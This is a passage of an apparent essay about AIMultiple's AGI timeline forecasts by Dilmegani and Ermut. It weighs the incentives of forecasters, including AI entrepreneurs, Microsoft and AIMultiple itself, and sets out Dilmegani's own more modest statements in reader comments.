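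Dilmegani and Ermut write that AI entrepreneurs predict earlier dates for AGI than researchers do, which is to be expected because entrepreneurs benefit from interest in AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested that 10 percent economic growth in the developed world would be a sign of AGI. They respond that Microsoft, by contrast, had a reason to prefer a late date, because AGI would end its exclusive partnership with OpenAI.

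This is a useful warning, but a forecaster with a motive can still be right. The heads of AI companies see new models before the public does, so they may know something that surveyed researchers don't. AIMultiple also has an interest, since AI labs are among its paying subscribers and the forecast page includes an offer to automate a reader's business processes with AI agents.

### Dilmegani's own words

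Dilmegani shares the byline with Ermut on the text that expresses all these views. The claims he makes alone on the page are much more modest. In August 2020, he told a reader that most computer scientists working on AI would agree that replicating the human brain's capabilities is possible. In September 2021, he agreed with another reader that a better understanding of the mind would help AGI research.

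Dilmegani has said less about when AGI will arrive. When a commenter called people who predicted AGI in 2060 idiots, he replied in January 2021, "I'll be quite happy if I get to see 2060".

His interviews on Korea24 and American Variety Radio would be the best places to look for a fuller personal view. AIMultiple links to a recording of the Korea24 interview but does not summarise his answers in either.
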